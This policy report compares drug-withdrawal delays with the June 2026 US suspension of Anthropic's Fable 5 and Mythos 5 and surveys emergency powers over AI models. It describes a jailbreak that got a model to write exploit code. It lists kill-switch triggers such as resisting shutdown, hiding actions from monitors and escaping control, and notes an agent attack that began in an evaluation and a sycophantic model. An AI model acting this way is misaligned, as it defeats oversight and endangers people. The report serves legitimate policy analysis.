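| New active substances in Canada, approved 1990–2009 | 528 | Not counted | 19 |

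The percentages are not directly comparable, because the counts for cancer and rare diseases include any new warning on the label. Only six of the 52 cancer drugs received a new boxed warning. Eleven are listed as withdrawn, but only two withdrawals were related to safety. The only suspension among the rare-disease drugs was of the leukaemia drug Iclusig in 2013, and it lasted two months.

Safety problems have also had less time to emerge in recent drugs. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and that only half of new boxed warnings come in the first seven years.

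Regulators do not always tell the public about the same hazards, even where they share an approval system. The EU study compared safety communications in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. All four national regulators had issued at least one communication for only 17 of the 53 medicines with a safety action. The British regulator had done so for 45 and the Spanish for 21.

### How long withdrawal takes

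*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the largest study of delay. They searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for medicines withdrawn anywhere in the world because of side effects, and found the first published report of the relevant harm for each. They excluded herbal and non-prescription products, and medicines withdrawn solely for commercial reasons. Nearly all the withdrawals were between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18%, and a quarter of withdrawals involved deaths.

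The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for a quarter of the medicines it was 15 years or more. The median was three years for drugs launched after 1960, but that group is missing recent drugs with long delays. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could enter the study only if a country had withdrawn it within about eight years. Among drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found that delays did not consistently shorten.

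Some of this delay is unavoidable. The first published report may describe one patient, whose illness could have had another cause, and a regulator that withdrew a drug after every such report would take useful treatments away from many people. But the evidence was often still weak at the time of withdrawal. For 71% of the medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports. Only 6% had a randomised trial, and 1% a systematic review. The proportion relying on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group had only 26 drugs.

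Doctors and researchers published the first report of harm sooner for newer drugs, but regulators and companies did not then withdraw the drugs correspondingly faster. A law that shortens the deadline for reporting a hazard may therefore do little for patients unless the regulator also has a deadline for deciding. The EU's 60-day limit for PRAC is such a deadline, but it dates from 2012, too late to have had much effect on this study's results.

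Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Some of the 179 may never have been sold elsewhere, so the figure does not prove that other regulators ignored a danger. The pattern in Africa is harder to explain that way. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, Onakpoya and colleagues counted 63 medicines withdrawn in Africa and 309 in Europe, and the delays after the first report were usually longer in Africa than in Europe or North America. They cite a World Health Organization finding that 39% of African countries lacked adequate capacity to regulate medicines. A company that stops selling a harmful drug in one country can keep selling it in another until the regulator there acts.

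## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government has no recall procedure for AI models like the one it has for medical devices. In June 2026, when officials decided that two of Anthropic's newest models posed a national security risk, they used export control law, which governs what American firms may send abroad. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer within hours and restored them only after more than two weeks of private talks. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the episode looked.

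### From release to return

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and that the government had approved its deployment.

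| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
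| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. The models were still up when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

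### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order Anthropic to switch the models off. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

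Blocking other countries, as OpenAI once blocked Italy, would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Boston connects from an American address. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, with a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal tools can pass foreign employees' requests to the model without those employees logging in to Anthropic.

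This explanation works better for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had few users, all at organisations Anthropic had picked, and those organisations could probably have checked their staff within days. Its shutdown therefore had more to do with the fact that the order took effect immediately and covered partners' foreign employees, whom Lutnick exempted two weeks later. Officials may not have minded the wider shutdown, since according to the Anthropic source they had asked for both models to come down that afternoon.

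### Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told reporters only that it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

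Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was milder. Published on the night of the shutdown, it described a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. The company may not yet have had all the facts, but the omission matters because code that exploits a flaw is a step closer to an attack than a list of flaws.

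By June 30 Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The company concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its safety classifiers block as a precaution, and not to the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous.

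If Anthropic ran these tests properly, they are good evidence about the cases in the report, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder problems that the other models would have failed. Officials had reason to worry about that, because only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told *The Atlantic* that Fable 5 was "working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave her the report, but she said the company was not paying her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter is better evidence that defenders wanted the model than that the bypass was harmless.

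### The government's case

Lutnick's letter concerned a different danger from the one in Amazon's report. According to Reuters, which saw a copy, he wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He did not say which military uses he had in mind, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, and Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics.

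David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the bypass, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or take the model down. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He thought a bypass that gave access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. His account is second-hand, and he presented it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government.

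Other reporting supports part of this account. According to Fortune (2026), officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites Politico in reporting that Amodei resisted pulling Fable 5 voluntarily. So it seems fairly clear that Anthropic declined to take the model down. It is much less clear whether it also refused to fix the bypass, because Anthropic's source says nobody had told the company what the threat was.

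In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the official account to a House committee. When a member asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, does such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

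Kessler's answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's account that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch as well as the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards may still have one serious gap, or CAISI may have reached its view after June 12. No evaluation has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

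Suspicions about Chinese access may explain some of the mismatch between the letter and the bypass. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who says the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to a Mythos model. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. If Chinese access was the main worry, repairing Fable 5's classifiers would have done little to address it.

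Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the suspension. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such an informal process makes retaliation easy, whether or not any took place here.

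### The conditions of return

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. This order makes sense if the government trusted named users more than it trusted the classifiers. Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, depended on those classifiers.

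Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not give a figure for variations on the technique. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If one attempt in 100 worked and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

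The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, although it promised to reduce them. Anthropic said the bypass had allowed only harmless work, so by its account the classifier mostly blocked customers' legitimate uses. The classifier made the model safer only if the officials were right about the danger.

Anthropic also promised the government:

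- early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and the chance to test the safeguards that Anthropic builds in response
- threat intelligence reports before publication
- staff and computing power for joint research

Anthropic committed to work with other companies on a scale for grading jailbreaks, which became the CJS draft, and to set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. It named no penalty for breaking these commitments. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary process in the president's executive order of June 2.

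It is not known which of these steps persuaded the government. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and to two weeks of work with Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what specific changes or assurances had led to the decision. Another developer in the same position would not know whether it needed a better classifier, a promise of early access or a better relationship with the White House.

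### The dispute over the order's legality

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The second provision names particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

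A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since users never receive the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked that power.

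The government's best reply is that access could slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts this argument because export rules don't treat the release of a program's compiled code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority "plausible" but the facts unclear.

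Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. A court might have settled the question, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

### Should the government have waited?

The best argument for the order is that a government facing a possible cyberattack cannot wait for proof. Officials had heard from a credible company that a model's safeguards had failed, and they could not know who else had found the same way around them. If they waited and were wrong, the victims could be hospitals or power companies. Medical regulators also stop sales on incomplete evidence.

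Urgency can justify short notice, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic received no written reasons, or why the other models stayed online if they could do the same things. The government could have described the bypass to the company in confidence without helping attackers. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick about the other models in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order.

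Anthropic also objected more broadly that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks. This is probably true, but it supports setting a threshold for recalls and does not show that the Amazon finding fell below one. The company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute.

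Some critics worried about the effect on reporting. Maldonado warns in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if the response is a recall. In this case a partner reported the flaw. A company that depends on another's model might hesitate to report a flaw if it could lose access the same evening, while a competitor might be too eager to report one. There is little evidence of either effect so far. Anthropic, however, agreed to tell the government more and opened a public programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. It had just lost its best products for more than two weeks, so its promises are weak evidence of what other companies will volunteer.

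Maldonado also argues that the government could have acted more narrowly by giving Anthropic a fixed time to repair the safeguards, restricting the specific behaviour in the meantime, and escalating only if the repair failed. She treats the return of Mythos 5 to vetted organisations as proof that a partial measure was possible. This is convincing for Mythos 5, since Anthropic already had a short list of partners on June 12, but less so for Fable 5, which had no comparable list of trusted users and whose new classifier did not exist yet. Anthropic could perhaps have routed all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a repair, though this would have caused even more false alarms. If Sacks is right that the administration first offered Anthropic the choice of fixing the bypass, the government did try something narrower, but only for a matter of hours.

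The order also alarmed allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many of them were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, on the danger of a country being "unplugged overnight". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees. He allows that the order may have been disproportionate, but does not think it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

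### The order compared with a mandatory device recall

The FDA's power to order a device recall is a useful comparison because it also lets officials stop a product's use before the company gets a hearing.

| Step | Mandatory device recall | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Death or serious harm is more likely than not, with the grounds stated in the order | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without specifics |
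| Notice | The firm can consult with the FDA before the order | Calls on the day of the order; accounts differ on what officials disclosed |
| Hearing | Within 10 working days of the order, if the firm asks and has a real dispute about the facts | No hearing; private talks |
| Scope | Distributors, health professionals and facilities, but not individual patients | Every foreign national, and in effect every user |
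| Ending | The firm carries out a recall plan that the FDA has reviewed | The secretary withdraws the controls, without published criteria |

The FDA's finding has to meet a higher threshold than the one Lutnick had to meet under export law. He did not have to show that serious harm from Fable 5 was more likely than not, and nobody has shown this publicly. A lower threshold may be reasonable for cyberattacks, because their likelihood is hard to estimate. But the FDA also has to state its grounds, whereas Anthropic had to work out the grounds for the suspension from a report it believed was the relevant one.

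A hearing on the FDA's timetable would have been due within 10 working days of the order, which, excluding the June 19 public holiday, meant by June 29, the day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. The FDA can then take another 15 working days to decide whether to order a recall, so a similar process might have kept the models offline for longer. But an official other than Lutnick would have examined the evidence, and the public might have learned whether the weaker models could do the same things. The health secretary's emergency power to suspend a drug may be a closer parallel, because it also needs only one cabinet member, but the drug company gets a hearing afterwards.

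The difference in scope comes partly from the technology. Some devices stay in patients' homes after an order, but stopping future access to a hosted model also removes it from everyone who already relies on it. The June 12 order also lacked device law's exception for hospitals that cannot safely do without a product, although British lawmakers said hospitals were among Fable 5's users, according to Maldonado. Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers whose software could switch to them were less affected.

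A device maker under a recall order knows what it must do to end the recall, because the recall plan lists the remaining steps. Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the suspension. In the first concession, on June 26, Lutnick let the listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

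## Government powers over AI models already in use

US officials had to use a power designed for exports to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. By December 2026, the EU had powers designed for AI, China had a rule for chatbots and similar services, and American lawmakers had made several proposals. These powers and proposals differ most in whether officials can do anything milder than switch a model off.

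### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models underneath them. Article 20 makes the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, responsible for acting first. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", and tell distributors and deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the national authorities. Medical device makers have nearly the same duty, but without the option to disable, which suits software that a provider can switch off remotely.

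Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans. If nobody objects, the other member states must act against the system too.

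The authority can start with a mild measure and impose harsher ones if the company refuses to act. This procedure works less well for a fault that breaks no rule. Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets an authority demand measures against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act, but a general chatbot is usually not high-risk. An update like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o would probably fall outside these powers unless its flattery amounted to harmful manipulation, which the Act bans.

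Most of this is not yet in use because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 20. Those duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities can use Article 79 mainly against banned practices.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission acts directly on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a model's provider and run its own tests on the model. It has also been able, under Article 93, to ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU, and the office can then run its own evaluation.

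The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June had no such legal force.

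Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request safeguards against a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled under only the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less evidence for a withdrawal than for a safeguard. Courts would probably demand strong reasons for a withdrawal anyway, since EU measures must be proportionate, but companies cannot tell from the text how strong those reasons must be.

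The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, fills part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, they must restrict the model (for example by changing its licence), withdraw it or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must do so in advance, and the AI Office can hold it to them.

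### China's duty to stop, remove and retrain

China's rule covers a much more ordinary failure, illegal content. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers such content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit functions, or suspend or end their service.

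Unlike the Western rules, this one requires providers to retrain the model. Deleting an answer or blocking a phrase leaves the trained tendency in place, and the Chinese regulators evidently wanted providers to fix the cause as well. Their April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain. The final version dropped the deadline, which was sensible because retraining is unpredictable.

If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can act before any deaths or disaster occur. But "illegal content" in China includes speech that the government considers a threat to its rule, so regulators can use the same procedure to make providers fix dangerous answers and to censor politically unwelcome ones.

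### The American proposals

Two bills before Congress and a set of recommendations in California would create emergency powers over AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom released California's recommendations on November 18, 2026.

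| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | State officials |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control |
| Evidence | The secretary's determination, after consulting two other officials | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Compelling evidence |
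| Measures | "Proportionate" action, up to shutdown | Suspension or restriction, in whole or in part | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Challenge | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court | Hearing; federal court once the order is final | State order takes effect at once; a court can block it temporarily |
| End of the order | No expiry date | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | When the imminent danger has passed |

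None of the three was law at the start of December 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended on January 3, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. His bill may have better prospects in the new Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

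The FRONTIER Act was also in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), and its two main sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte, were increasingly divided. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

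Two years after vetoing a bill that included a kill switch requirement, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations are not binding. Legislators were due back on December 7, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably sign or veto any resulting bill.

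California's plans also depend on Congress. The original FRONTIER Act bars states from regulating three areas, but emergency shutdown is not among them, so California could perhaps keep a power to stop a model. The federal law would be much more likely to override the state's proposals for mandatory audits and the other changes listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, including a 48-hour limit for reporting critical incidents. The state could end up with the authority to shut a model down but without a right to the reports it would need to decide when to use it.

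### What would trigger an order

The Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident. In the first, a system resists a lawful instruction to shut down. In the second, it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend. In the fourth, it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The list does not rank incidents by severity, so hiding one trivial action from a monitor is a covered incident, as is causing 10 deaths.

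Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill might not have covered that attack, for two reasons. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer their systems to third parties. The attack began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

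This gap may be narrower than it looks. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as testing in a "controlled environment", and an agent that has reached another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. The point about the unreleased model is also disputable, because the attacker combined that model with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence, and the government would have had to argue over definitions during an emergency. The homeland security secretary could later change by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but not what counts as an incident. Congress would have to close that gap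 itself, which it could do by excluding from the definition only tests that stay inside their environment.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because the commerce secretary's power extends to a model's development and internal use as well as its release. But its threshold for harm is much higher. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded human control, and the risk must be present or impending. A break-in at one company would not normally threaten that much harm, although the secretary could argue that the next target might be a hospital network or a power grid.

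The FRONTIER Act requires far greater harm but less certainty than the FDA's rule for ordering a device recall. A "foreseeable and material" risk could be well below even odds, which would not meet the FDA's standard. Requiring less certainty seems right for rare disasters, because a government that waited until a mass-casualty cyberattack was more likely than not would usually act too late.

California's proposed emergency shutdown power would cover a serious risk of losing human control as well as a catastrophic threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. CalMatters describes the power as one for cases in which the company refuses to contain a system. That condition would give the developer the first chance to act, as device law does.

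### Who supplies the evidence

In June, officials and Anthropic could not agree on whether Fable 5 had done anything that other models couldn't do. The FRONTIER Act would not clearly settle such a dispute. It excludes harm from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly capable model. Anthropic therefore could not rely on this exclusion by showing that rival models gave the same answers. It could still argue that the main definition doesn't apply, because that definition covers help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", and anyone can open an account with a rival. The drafters seem to have wanted to stop developers from using one another's weak safeguards as an excuse, but only the exclusion is worded to do so.

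The bill's rules for how the government must present its evidence do improve on what happened in June. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging the risk, the secretary must apply them and attach the result. Some of the evidence would come from outside the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers would have no such verifier, though an emergency order could apply to them too.

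A verifier that depends on the developer for work may hesitate to make that referral. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's expert panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would reduce that pressure. The Kill Switch Act relies more on the government's own inquiries. It would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it and allow the department to subpoena documents and testimony. Subpoenas are useful for investigating an incident afterwards, but they are too slow when the government must decide within hours whether to stop a model.

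### Challenging an order and getting out of it

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not require the secretary to tell the company the reasons for an order, set an end date or name the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must report to Congress, but the public might learn nothing beyond what the company has to tell its users.

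The FRONTIER Act is much more detailed. Before issuing a first, provisional order, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger leaves no time for this. The order must state its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would end the risk. It lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing within 10 days, the secretary must show the developer the information behind the order, prove that the evidence is adequate and decide within 30 days. After that, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it by making a new finding. The developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

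The bill's safeguards are weakest in the first 45 days. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the secretary has made it final, and the hearing officer works for the secretary. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the entire suspension could have happened under a provisional order without court review. Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill, because it would have had reasons, a list of conditions and a deadline. The public would have seen the secretary's explanation for lifting the order, possibly redacted, but not the order itself, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions.

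The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to what happened in June, but it might not have prevented it. A future secretary could cite the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

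A company that ignored an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act and up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would also allow a prison term of up to 10 years for anyone who wilfully violates an order. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

### Steps between doing nothing and shutdown

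The Kill Switch Act has the most explicit list of intermediate steps. Its term for them, "graduated deployment-corrections framework", echoes the title of the 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams. The steps include slowing the model down, limiting its users or computing power, disabling a capability, and moving customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Including the move to an earlier version would put rollback into federal law.

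But the secretary only has to consider requiring this framework. The steps companies must be able to take are cruder: stopping the model from running, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting it down. The framework is meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, so a credible warning alone would not allow even an order to slow the model down. Officials were in roughly that position on June 12, when they had a report of a bypass, though no one has publicly shown that an attack had occurred.

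The FRONTIER Act has no list, but its orders could be much more precise. The secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels, or make a restriction depend on whether a certain safeguard is in place. With this power, Lutnick could have barred Fable 5 only from cybersecurity work in June and left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners. However, the emergency section does not require the secretary to prefer a narrow order to a total one. California's recommendations include such a rule and would also require the state's emergency services office to investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. A judge might struggle to decide within days whether a narrower measure would have worked, but officials who have to defend their choice are more likely to look for one.

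All three American proposals offer graduated responses, but only above a high threshold. None of these emergency powers corresponds to the FDA's notification order for devices. The seven deaths that Abbott reported as associated with its glucose sensors would fall short of the Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths. Neither those deaths nor the 860 serious injuries would count under the FRONTIER Act, because they did not happen in a single incident. Harm from a chatbot that gives bad advice to millions of people would also be spread across many separate incidents.

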